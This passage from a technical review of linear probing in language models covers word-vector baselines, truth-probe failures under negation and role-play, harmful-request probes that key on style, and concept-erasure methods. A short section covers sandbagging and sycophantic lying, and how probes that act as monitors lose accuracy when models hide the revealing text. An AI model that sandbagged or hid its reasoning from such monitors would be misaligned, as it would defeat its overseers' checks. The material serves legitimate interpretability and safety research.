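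An older comparison was less favorable to language models. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) used probes to predict the coordinates of 3,527 cities. Compared with probes trained on shuffled coordinates, error fell by 50% with word2vec, 56% with the larger BERT, 45% with the smaller BERT and 36% with GPT-2. Gurnee and Tegmark attributed the weak results to small models, but didn't test word vectors on their own much larger dataset.

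Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, did. For a name with several words, he averaged the words' vectors. He also used Wikipedia2Vec, which assigns each Wikipedia article a fixed vector based on the words around links to it and the articles it is linked with. All the scores below are for names that have such an article vector:

| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, deaths |
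| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec words, averaged over the name | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

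Much of the published R² can therefore be achieved without a language model. The article vectors are a demanding baseline because each is already matched to the right person or place, while a language model has to work out which one a name refers to. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of the place names. Pythia's median error for places is half that of the article vectors, although their R² is nearly the same.

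Another way to isolate what the layers contribute is to keep the trained word vectors and randomise everything above them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* did this with Pythia-160m, a much smaller model than Llama-2-7B. R² for places was about 0.45 in the input vectors and about 0.38 after the last random layer, and the trained layers were only slightly better. In Llama-2-7B the layers matter far more. Barenholtz averaged that model's input vectors over each name and got 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, against 0.88 for both at the best layer. A result about one model's layers therefore doesn't necessarily hold for a bigger model.

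### How word counts can make a map

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why word vectors should contain maps and timelines at all. They assume that how often two places or dates appear together depends only on the distance between them, apart from how common each one is:

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) C(distance between i and j)

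Word embeddings roughly compress a table of such co-occurrences. Under this assumption, the main patterns in the table are waves. In the simplest case, a scale from −1 to 1 whose ends join up, the vector of a word at position x has coordinates proportional to sin(πx), cos(πx), sin(2πx), cos(2πx) and so on. If C falls smoothly with distance, the slowest waves are the strongest. None of these coordinates is the position itself, but a linear probe can add them up to a straight line:

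x = (2/π) [ sin(πx) − ½ sin(2πx) + ⅓ sin(3πx) − … ]

The first wave alone gives an R² of 0.61, and the first three give 0.83. So a probe can find a "time direction" even though the vectors trace a curve through many dimensions.

Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of language models. Even after they deleted every co-occurrence of one month with another, the months still formed a circle in the right order, because words like "ski" tend to appear near "December" and words like "beach" near "August". *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries, such as those among the chords in Bach's chorales.

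Statistics about which words appear together can produce a rough map, which undermines the choice Gurnee and Tegmark posed between superficial statistics and a representation of the real world. Finding such a map in a model doesn't show that the model learned more than these statistics, but a map learned from them can still represent the real world.

### Holding out countries and continents

Gurnee and Tegmark also worried that their probe could get all its geography from its training labels. Suppose a model has a separate yes-or-no feature for each country. The probe could multiply each feature by that country's latitude and add up the results, which would put every town at the centre of its country.

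Barenholtz measured how well this strategy works. Predicting each place's position as the average for its true country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than for any Llama-2 model. Predicting each figure's year of death as the average for their century gives an R² that rounds to 1.00. A probe could therefore reach an R² of 0.91 on randomly chosen test places using only country information.

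To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. They measured the error for each place as the share of all places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was, so chance is 0.5 and lower is better. Leaving out countries raised the 70B model's error from 0.071 to 0.164. For historical figures, leaving out whole centuries raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119. The probe tended to put held-out countries in the right direction but the wrong place, which the researchers considered weak evidence of a real map. A hierarchy of features for larger regions could produce the same result.

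When Barenholtz left whole continents out of the probe's training data, every representation did worse than guessing the average position. Llama-2-7B's R² fell from 0.89 to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, and GloVe's fell to −0.52 and −0.89. This is a harsh test, because without the Americas a probe sees few far-western longitudes and has to extrapolate. Llama-2-7B missed the longitudes of American places by a median of 152 degrees, but its latitudes for Asia were off by only 6.5 degrees, compared with 12 for GloVe.

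Dates held up better in the middle of the range. When everyone who died between 1600 and 1814 was left out of the probe's training data, the median error for those people was 97 years with Llama-2-7B, about the same as its overall error on a random split, and 183 years with GloVe. The probe seems able to interpolate between periods it was trained on, but it is unreliable beyond them.

### What remains to credit to the model

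Probes on Llama-2-7B's layers predict clearly better than probes on its input vectors, and much more precisely than probes on any of the word vectors. Barenholtz argues that most of the gain comes from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. This is true of the gain in R², but his results also suggest that the model represents more about places than which country they are in.

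Within countries, the standard probe's predictions correlated with true latitude and longitude at only 0.35 and 0.23 (0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe). But only about 4% of the variance in location lies within countries, so getting those details right does little to reduce the overall error that the probe is trained to minimise. Barenholtz then removed everything in the activations that a country label could predict. R² fell to 0.01 or less, but a new probe trained on the remainder reached correlations of 0.55 and 0.53 within countries. The correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39 after Barenholtz also removed what word vectors could predict. Llama-2-7B therefore has considerable linearly readable information about where places lie within a country, and most of it isn't in the word vectors. For years of death, the equivalent correlation was only 0.13, and it fell to 0.03 when what word vectors could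 predict was also removed.

Gurnee and Tegmark also found some evidence that Llama-2-7B uses information about time. The activity of one neuron correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books, and fixing that activity at different values changed the decade that the model predicted for a work. Comparing probe scores could not show that the model uses this information. However, they tested the intervention on only three prompts.

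The same baseline is relevant to claims about internal states. Tagliabue and colleagues reported in 2026 that 25 language models have a direction for pain, which separated painful situations from matched controls with AUROCs of 0.91 to 1.00. Using averaged word vectors on the same sentences, Barenholtz got 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.73 for the best method based on keywords or other surface features. The gap between word vectors and language models was larger for distinguishing pain from intense positive experiences. Word vectors reached only 0.66 to 0.71, while all the language models reportedly separated the two. Word vectors also picked out each of 12 emotions, with an average AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88, in stories that didn't name the character's emotion but could still contain related words, such as the vocabulary of funerals in a story about grief.

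### Baselines to run

Selectivity can't replace these comparisons, because random labels are equally meaningless for a trained model, an untrained one and a table of word vectors. Each baseline should get the same examples, the same split and its own tuned penalty. The number of dimensions also matters, since a larger activation gives the probe more features to use. Probes on Llama-2-7B still scored 0.86 and 0.87 on coordinates after its activations were reduced to 300 dimensions, the size of the word vectors.

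A tie with a baseline doesn't prove that the model lacks the direction. The direction may come from the model's input vectors, and later layers may still use it.

| Baseline | What a clear win over it shows |
| --- | --- |
| Fully random network, with several random seeds | Training made the property easier to read than the architecture and its width do |
| Trained input vectors with random layers above them | Training the layers helped, beyond what the input vectors supply |
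| The model's own input vectors, averaged over the text | The layers add something that isn't linearly readable from the separate tokens |
| Word counts or averaged static word vectors | The model has readable information beyond simple word associations |
| Static vectors for identified people or places | The advantage goes beyond knowing which person or place the name refers to |
| The average for each item's true group, such as its country | The probe reads differences within groups |
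| The same static vectors, with whole groups left out of training | The model relates unfamiliar groups to familiar ones better than word associations do |

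## Checking that the probe reads the concept and not something correlated with it

A probe can have high selectivity and still read the wrong property, like the imagined sentiment probe that read only exclamation marks. Beating an untrained network and a table of word vectors doesn't rule this out either. Researchers can check for it by testing the probe on examples that have the concept without the correlated property, or the reverse. They have done this most thoroughly for truth and for harmful requests, where many probes with near-perfect scores failed the test and some ranked nearly every example the wrong way round.

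### Two properties, one set of labels

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe on 1,000 statements. All the true ones sound familiar ("Paris is in France") and all the false ones sound odd ("Paris is in Australia"):

| | Sounds familiar | Sounds odd |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True | 500 | 0 |
| False | 0 | 500 |

Suppose a set of 1,000 statements contains only familiar truths and unfamiliar falsehoods. A probe that detects only familiarity would label all 1,000 correctly as true or false, and it would do just as well on held-out statements from the same source. Only unfamiliar truths, such as "Australia is wider than the Moon", and familiar falsehoods, such as "The Great Wall is visible from the Moon", could show that the probe isn't detecting truth.

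More generally, let q be the share of examples in each class whose familiarity matches the label. A probe that reads only familiarity has an accuracy of q, and its AUROC is also q if ties count as half. It therefore scores 1 where the two properties always agree, 0.5 where they are unrelated and 0 where they always disagree.

If the model represents both properties, the probe will usually blend them. Let truth t and familiarity f each be +1 or −1, and suppose they move the activation by distances a and b along perpendicular directions u and v of length 1:

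h = a t u + b f v

In the training data t always equals f, so the difference of means is 2(a u + b v). The score of a new example along that direction is proportional to

a² t + b² f

For a familiar falsehood, t is −1 and f is +1, so the score is b² − a². If familiarity moves the activation twice as far as truth does, it counts four times as much in the score, and the probe scores familiar falsehoods as true. A logistic probe with a penalty on large weights mixes truth and familiarity in much the same way, because the smallest weights that separate the two classes also lie along a u + b v.

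### Finding truth without labels

Truth probes attract so much work because a model may output something false even though its activations contain the right answer. Labels are also a problem here, since people can't label statements whose truth they don't know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels by relying on logic. Their method, contrast-consistent search, has three steps:

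1. Answer every question both ways, for instance "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻).
2. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply read the last word.
3. Train a linear probe p to minimise the average of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. The second term keeps the probe from giving every answer a probability of 0.5, which would add 0.25 to the loss for each question.

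The method answered 71.2% of questions correctly, averaged over five models and ten datasets. Asking the models directly, with their answers balanced between the two options, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on labels gave 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions before the real ones. In UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, this lowered the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

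These results suggest that the probe follows something more stable than the model's output, but the objective isn't specific to truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can satisfy it perfectly by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, let g be 1 if a question mentions an animal and 0 otherwise, and set p(x⁺) = g and p(x⁻) = 1 − g. The first term becomes [g − g]² = 0. The second is also 0, because one of g and 1 − g is always 0.

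The proof doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can compute such a property or that training will find it, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding such properties to the data. They randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of prompts containing film reviews, then gave the prompts to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. The method's accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, and in many runs the probe identified the added word every time. The runs differed only in the probe's random starting weights.

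In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With an instruction-tuned model, the researchers had to repeat the opinion several times to get a similarly clear result. They also note that these probes may track only whether two words in the prompt match, rather than Alice's opinion.

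Probes trained on labels still worked well in all these experiments, so the right answer could be decoded from the activations. The unsupervised method, however, tended to find whatever stood out most in them. A simpler method that takes the direction of greatest variation among the contrast pairs, and ignores consistency, made similar predictions. Most of the original success therefore probably came from the contrast pairs rather than the logical objective.

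### What the word "not" does to a truth probe

Even a probe trained with labels can learn something that only coincides with them. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt a probe by Azaria and Mitchell on LLaMA 30B. After training on statements about other topics, the probes classified 81% to 83% of scientific facts correctly, depending on the layer. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they got 37% to 41% right. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53% and 60%.

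Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that merely correlates with truth. That conclusion is reasonable for these probes, but the probes were small multilayer networks that read late layers of one model, so their failure is weak evidence about whether a linear truth direction exists elsewhere.

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark offered stronger evidence for a truth direction. They first looked for activations that influence the model's output and then probed those. They found directions that generalised across topics and sentence structures, and concluded that sufficiently large models linearly represent the truth of factual statements. They also tested whether their probes were only separating likely from unlikely text. Their study covered particular layers and simple factual statements, and both restrictions turned out to matter.

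In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) repeated the negation test at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes on affirmative sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative sentences. On negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, while those from middle layers did well.

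The explanation builds on *Truth is Universal*, in which Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler argued that truth varies along two directions. *Truth is Universal* reports 94% accuracy on simple statements for a classifier that takes both into account. One direction separates true from false in any sentence, and the other reverses when the sentence contains a negation. With s equal to +1 for affirmative sentences and −1 for negated ones,

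h = a t u + b t s v

This is the earlier formula with t s in place of familiarity. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences learns a blend of the two directions, so its score on a negated sentence is proportional to t(a² − b²). If b is larger than a, the probe gets every negated sentence wrong.

Poulis and colleagues measured the share of truth-related variance along each direction. At layer 7, the share was about 0.1 for the general direction and 0.38 for the reversing one. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues studied, it was about 0.33 for both, and after that the general direction dominated. The difference a² − b² therefore changes from negative to positive, which fits the reversal in early layers and the later recovery.

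Poulis and colleagues say the early probes mainly capture sentence polarity, meaning whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. Polarity can't fully explain the probes' results, because a probe that only detected "not" would score 0.5 on a test set where every sentence contains it. A probe that scores 0 must detect something like whether the city and the country belong together, which adding "not" doesn't change.

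In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), Bao and colleagues suspect that failures on negation depend more on the model than on the type of probe. The layer clearly matters too. A researcher who tested only layer 7 of Llama 3.1 8B would have concluded that the model has no general truth direction, but testing only a middle layer would have led to the opposite conclusion.

### How far truth directions transfer

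In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer was correct, rather than whether a statement it read was true. They used seven datasets, mostly with Qwen 2.5 7B. Probes trained on one of three general-knowledge question sets worked on the other two, but probes for biology and mathematics mostly didn't transfer. Probes trained on six datasets also scored much lower on the seventh than probes trained on the seventh itself.

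*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes transferred well between five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. They scored only about 0.55 when the model lied to please the user by changing its answer to match the user's. Yet a probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as the best single probe. Ying and colleagues infer that a general truth direction exists and that training on one domain often fails to find it.

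A probe that scores well after training on several domains together doesn't establish that they share a general direction, just as poor transfer between domains doesn't rule one out. Suppose that each domain has its own direction, at right angles to the others, and that activations vary along it only within that domain. The sum of those directions would then work in every domain, even though the domains share no direction. Azizian and colleagues found something close to this when training one probe on all seven datasets worked roughly as well as adding up the weights of seven separate probes. The transfer between Ying's five kinds of truth is better evidence of a general direction, because the probe was tested on a domain it had seen no examples from.

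Ying and colleagues can also predict transfer from the angle between two probes. The ordinary cosine explained 56% of the variation in transfer scores, and a version weighted by the covariance Σ of the test activations explained 98%:

cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀ Σ w₂ / √[(w₁ᵀ Σ w₁)(w₂ᵀ Σ w₂)]

Unlike an ordinary cosine, the weighted cosine does not depend on the units of the activations. The near-perfect fit is less surprising than it looks, because the weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and a probe whose scores closely match those of an almost perfect probe must also do well.

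Difficulty limits how well a probe transfers, even within one subject. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on claims about how many of two cities are in a given country, then tested it on lists of five cities. It scored 0.57, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. Yet a probe trained on one-step sums averaged 0.96 on their simple statements about cities, even though the subject was different. The longer lists also make longer sentences, so length could partly explain the failure.

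### When the direction flips during a conversation

Truth probes can also fail on questions they classified correctly a few messages earlier. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions about basic science. They supplied the answers themselves and recorded the model's activation at the word "Yes" or "No", so they could compare right and wrong answers to the same question.

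Researchers first told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two wrongly answered questions. Its accuracy on general factual questions then fell from 99% to 11.8%. The probe also began to score wrong answers higher than correct ones. It may therefore have been detecting the answer that the situation calls for, which is normally the true one.

Lampinen and colleagues then added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data, labeled by the real answers, so that training had to produce a direction that works in both settings. They tested this direction on a role-play in which the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The direction mostly still worked for general science questions. For questions about chakras it reversed, and the model's own accuracy on them fell from 77.8% to 0%.

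The same thing happened in a conversation about whether the model is conscious, where it is less clear which answers are factual. When two copies of a model argued opposite sides, the direction flipped back and forth with the speaker. Replaying a conversation written by a different model had a similar effect. Science-fiction stories presented as stories had a much weaker effect. The effect was also weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion one.

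Lampinen and colleagues think the activations follow the role the model is playing rather than a change in its knowledge. Training the probe on opposite-day examples removed one correlate of truth but left a closely related one, what the current character would say. They tested few conversations, so it's hard to say how common these reversals are in ordinary use.

### Probes for harmful requests

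Developers would like to detect requests for help with something dangerous. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful prompts from benign ones in several open models, and accuracy on held-out prompts was above 98%. A naive Bayes classifier, which uses only how often short word sequences occur in each class, scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%, so the probes' high score required little more than vocabulary.

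Wang and colleagues next asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes' accuracy fell by 60 to 90 percentage points. In Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, it dropped from 99.5% to 20.6% on prompts based on one popular dataset.

All the rewritten prompts are benign, so an accuracy of 20.6% means the probe flagged 79.4% of them as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the same benign prompts in a different style, accuracy rose again, to between 83% and 100%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of benign prompts that contain alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

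This is strong evidence that the probes rely on the style of the request. Its content may still affect their scores, because accuracy only measures which side of the cut-off a score falls on. A probe could consistently score requests about bombs higher than requests about bread and still put both above the cut-off. The AUROC between the original and rewritten prompts would show whether the content affects the scores.

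The training data explain much of the failure. The harmful prompts came from one collection and the benign ones from another, so every difference between the collections coincided with the label. The probes also made the opposite error, missing harmful prompts. Across seven models, probes trained on one collection of forbidden questions detected at most 7.5% of the harmful prompts in another collection, HarmBench, and in one model they detected none. A plausible reason is that many HarmBench prompts are phrased as commands, like the benign prompts used in training.

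When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether prompts were harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. They conclude that the models understand harmfulness and the probes fail to use that understanding. This is probably right, but they report these scores only for the original prompts. The comparison would have been fairer if they had asked the models about the bread prompts.

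### Text that gives the answer away

Sometimes the correlated property is an explicit statement in the text. Researchers often get examples of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, by instructing the model to do it. A probe can then succeed by detecting the instruction or the model's written reasoning about following it.

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a 2026 workshop paper, measures the effect for sandbagging, flattery and bias. Filtering out the revealing text lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points. The researchers also trained models to show the behaviour without ever mentioning it. On these models, probes scored 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in the unfiltered tests. The sandbagging probe was therefore almost useless without the revealing text, and where that text is present, a monitor that reads the transcript might be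 enough. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, likewise found that lie-detecting probes do much worse on models trained to hold hidden beliefs.

### Scores far below chance

A probe that has lost its signal should score about 0.5. If a probe scores 0.1, reversing the sign of its output would give 0.9, so the activations still contain information about the label, but something has reversed the relationship the probe learned.

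Chance is rarely the explanation. For a useless probe tested on m positive and n negative examples, the standard deviation of the AUROC is about

√[(m + n + 1) / (12 m n)]

With 50 of each, this is 0.06, so a score of 0.1 is nearly seven standard deviations below 0.5. The results on truth suggest three better explanations:

- *A correlated property points the other way in the test data.* This is what negation does to probes on early layers.
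- *The activations have changed.* In Gemma 3, role-play reversed the direction for the same questions.
- *The labels themselves are reversed.* Ying and colleagues told a model to play a dishonest person and labelled true statements as the lies, because they go against what the user asked for. A probe trained on these labels scored 0.28 on ordinary truth. If it had learned plain truth from these labels, it would have learned it backwards and scored close to 0.

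*The Illusion of Intent*, another 2026 workshop paper, reports that probes for malicious prompts fell from an AUROC of 1.0 to below 0.10 after highly predictive words were removed. Keyword counting alone can't explain this drop, although the paper describes the probes as sophisticated keyword counters, because a keyword counter with no keywords left should score 0.5. The probes must also respond to something that remains in the text and is now more typical of the benign prompts. The deletions might have left the malicious prompts shorter or blander than the benign ones, for instance. Deleting the same number of words from the benign prompts would test this.

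Pooling different kinds of examples can hide a reversal. Take 1,000 statements and a probe that reads only whether the city and the country belong together:

| | Affirmative | Negated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True | 250, high scores | 250, low scores |
| False | 250, low scores | 250, high scores |
| AUROC within the column | 1 | 0 |

Over all 1,000 statements, the AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level. Researchers should therefore report a score for each column and fix the sign of the direction before testing. Burns and colleagues chose whichever sign gave the higher accuracy on each test set, so their method could never score below 50%, and a completely reversed probe would have scored 100%. Flipping the sign afterwards doesn't repair a probe, because in real use nobody knows which inputs are reversed.

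### Building a better test

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, show how to track down what a probe reads. They had three models answer factual questions both as a helpful assistant and as characters who reject the facts, such as a flat-earther. In the resulting data, the instruction at the start of the prompt predicts perfectly whether the answer is true. They therefore placed both the true and the false answer after the same instruction to play the character. Many of the eight linear probes they took from earlier work failed this test.

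The shared instruction removes one cue but introduces others, since a true answer from a flat-earther is also unlikely and out of character. To find out which cues mattered, von Klinski and colleagues built three more datasets, each setting one cue against truth:

| Cue | How the dataset sets it against truth |
| --- | --- |
| How likely the answer is | Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so a wrong answer becomes more probable |
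| What the character believes | The character privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13, with no instruction to say so |
| Whether the answer follows instructions | The prompt asks for square brackets, and only the wrong answer has them |

All eight probes failed at least one of these tests. A new linear probe, trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflict with instructions, passed all three and separated true from false answers best overall. Its success on the bracket test is the least surprising, because its training data already separated truth from following instructions.

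Datasets like these, in which the cue always opposes the label, are good for diagnosis because a probe that relies on the cue scores near 0, while one that picks up neither the cue nor the concept scores 0.5. If the cue and label are unrelated, both probes score 0.5. For training, it is better if the cue and label are unrelated, because a probe trained on reversed data could learn to predict the opposite of what the cue suggests.

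A good test of a probe combines four precautions:

| Precaution | Example | How to check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matched pairs, which differ only in the concept | "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Australia" | Both members have the same length, format and source |
| Shared vocabulary | Every country appears equally often in true and false statements | A classifier that only counts words scores about 0.5 |
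| Crossed labels | Equal numbers of true and false statements, both with and without "not" | The probe does well in every column, not just on average |
| Held-out formats | Train on statements, test on questions or dialogue | Training includes no example of the new format |

Even in matched pairs, the edit can give a probe a cue other than meaning. If the safe version of a harmful sentence always contains an extra "not", a probe can separate the pair by detecting the extra word. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) controls for this by replacing "not" with the meaningless "ttt". A probe that depends on the sentence's meaning should then stop separating the pair, while one that detects any added word will continue to separate it. Of the 16 models tested, those that had consistently separated harmful from safe sentences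 scored lower after the replacement, while the others showed no such drop.

Crossing the labels works only for cues that someone has thought of, and each additional cue doubles the number of cells. Truth, negation, likelihood and obedience already make 16. The held-out format matters because it can expose a cue that nobody suspected, although it won't identify that cue. The cells also need to be large enough. With 50 true and 50 false statements in a column, even a useless probe will often score 0.45 or 0.55, so small differences between columns mean little.

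## Deleting a direction to test whether the model needs it

Even a probe that passes every check so far shows only that a property is decodable. To find out whether the model uses the property, researchers often delete the direction that the probe found and measure how much worse the model performs. But the deletion can leave the property as easy to decode as before, in which case the size of the drop doesn't show whether the model uses it. More thorough methods remove everything linear probes can decode about the property, but they tend to remove other information too.

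### Properties that can't help the model

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data every sentence was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. For comparison, they trained the same models on equally many ordinary sentence pairs. They then froze the models and trained probes to recognise tense in new sentences. They also did this for the number of the subject and of the object, keeping each singular throughout. These are the results for one of their models, where chance is 50%:

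| Property | Probe accuracy, property varied in training | Probe accuracy, property constant in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When the models learned their word vectors from scratch, accuracy on tense fell to about 63% but was still nearly the same in both versions.

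In an artificial task, models had to say whether two strings began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random, and a probe could detect the "c" well above chance even though it was irrelevant to the task. Probes did worse on smaller models, which solved the task just as well, so models may keep useless information partly because they have spare capacity.

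### Why deleting one direction proves little

Let w be the probe's weights and ŵ the same vector rescaled to length 1. Deleting the direction means replacing each activation h with

h′ = h − (h · ŵ) ŵ

and running the rest of the model on h′. Researchers usually take a large drop in accuracy as evidence that the model needs the property, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't. Both conclusions assume that the property is gone from h′.

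Jiang tested this assumption in *Refit the Probe* by training a new probe on h′. The models had to track a property of their input as they read, such as how deeply brackets were nested, or parity (whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even). In a small transformer that tracked brackets, probe accuracy was 1.000 both before the deletion and after refitting. In a small Mamba model, which uses a different architecture, accuracy on parity went from 0.987 to 0.988. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the old one's.

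Jiang illustrates the problem with an activation that stores a yes-or-no property y twice, h = (y, y). If the probe reads the first coordinate, deleting its direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second. The deletion will make a model that reads the first coordinate fail even though y is still available, but it won't affect a model that reads the second, even though that model depends entirely on y.

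The example works only because the probe ignores one of the copies. A probe that weighted them equally would have ŵ = (1, 1)/√2, and deleting that direction would leave (0, 0). More generally, if δ is the difference between the average activations of the two classes, the deletion changes it to

δ − (δ · ŵ) ŵ

The remaining difference is zero only if ŵ is parallel to δ. Probe weights usually aren't, because training gives more weight to coordinates with less noise. If activations within a class are similar enough, a new probe can use even a small remaining difference to separate the classes.

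If deleting comparable random directions does little harm, a large drop still shows that the model relies on the deleted direction, as Pythia relied on its sentiment direction. It doesn't show how well the model would do without the information. A drop near zero shows even less, and it may depend on the layer. In a pretrained Mamba model fine-tuned to track brackets, the probe was most accurate at the last layer, but deleting its direction there removed only 0.7% of the model's accuracy above chance. Four layers earlier, the same edit removed 46%.

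### Deleting until no linear probe works

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, had already pointed out that one deletion isn't enough. Their method, *iterative nullspace projection*, works like this:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Delete every direction that the probe reads.
3. Train a new probe on what remains.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.
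5. Combine the deletions into a single projection.

After 35 rounds of deleting directions from the GloVe vectors for the most male- and female-biased words, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. A small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%, so the method hides the property only from linear probes.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used this method to test what BERT needs for its original task, predicting a hidden word from the rest of the sentence. They erased grammatical properties from the last layer and compared the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions:

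| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word prediction before | After erasure | After random deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical relation | 71.2% | 820 | 57.0% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 84.4% | 240 | 57.0% | 33.3% | 54.6% |
| Type of named entity | 90.7% | 95 | 57.7% | 48.4% | 56.9% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5% | 35 | 57.7% | 56.9% | 57.5% |
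| End of a phrase | 83.2% | 52 | 57.7% | 56.2% | 57.3% |

Phrase boundaries were easy to read at this layer, but BERT barely needed them there. Erasing them from middle layers did more harm, so the result doesn't mean that BERT never uses them. The experiment doesn't show whether BERT needs grammatical relations. Erasing them took more deletions than BERT's 768 dimensions, so practically nothing was left, and random deletions did exactly as much damage.

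The result for parts of speech is convincing partly because of the kind of mistakes BERT made after the deletion. Accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. Where the sentence needed "and" or "of", BERT predicted words like "rotate" and "say". Deleting random directions instead left accuracy on determiners at 84%.

### Erasing with fewer deletions

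Iterative projection deletes far more than necessary. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear probe can beat a constant guess, on any of the usual training losses, exactly when every class has the same average activation. Because these losses are convex, a linear probe's average loss on a class is at least as high as its loss on the class's average activation. If all the averages are the same, the probe gives the same output for each of them, so it can't do better than a constant guess.

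Erasing a property from linear probes therefore only requires making the averages equal. *Mean projection* does this by deleting the directions that separate the averages. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one such deletion hid gender in word vectors about as well as many rounds of iterative projection, with less change to the rest of the space. LEACE, the method that *LEACE* introduces, makes the smallest possible edit of this kind:

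r(h) = h − W⁺ P W (h − E[h])

Here W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the directions that covary with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. With k classes, LEACE deletes at most k − 1 directions, so a yes-or-no property requires deleting at most one. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that if the activations already have mean zero and equal variance in all directions, LEACE is the same as the ordinary formula for deleting a steering direction. Deleting one direction can therefore be enough, but that direction has to come from the class averages rather than a probe's weights.

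The choice of method makes a large difference to the result. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the BERT experiments in the version where BERT can see the word it has to predict. Its accuracy there starts at 94.1%. For 45 detailed parts of speech, they found:

| Method | Directions deleted | Word prediction after erasure | After random deletion |
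| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iterative projection | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |

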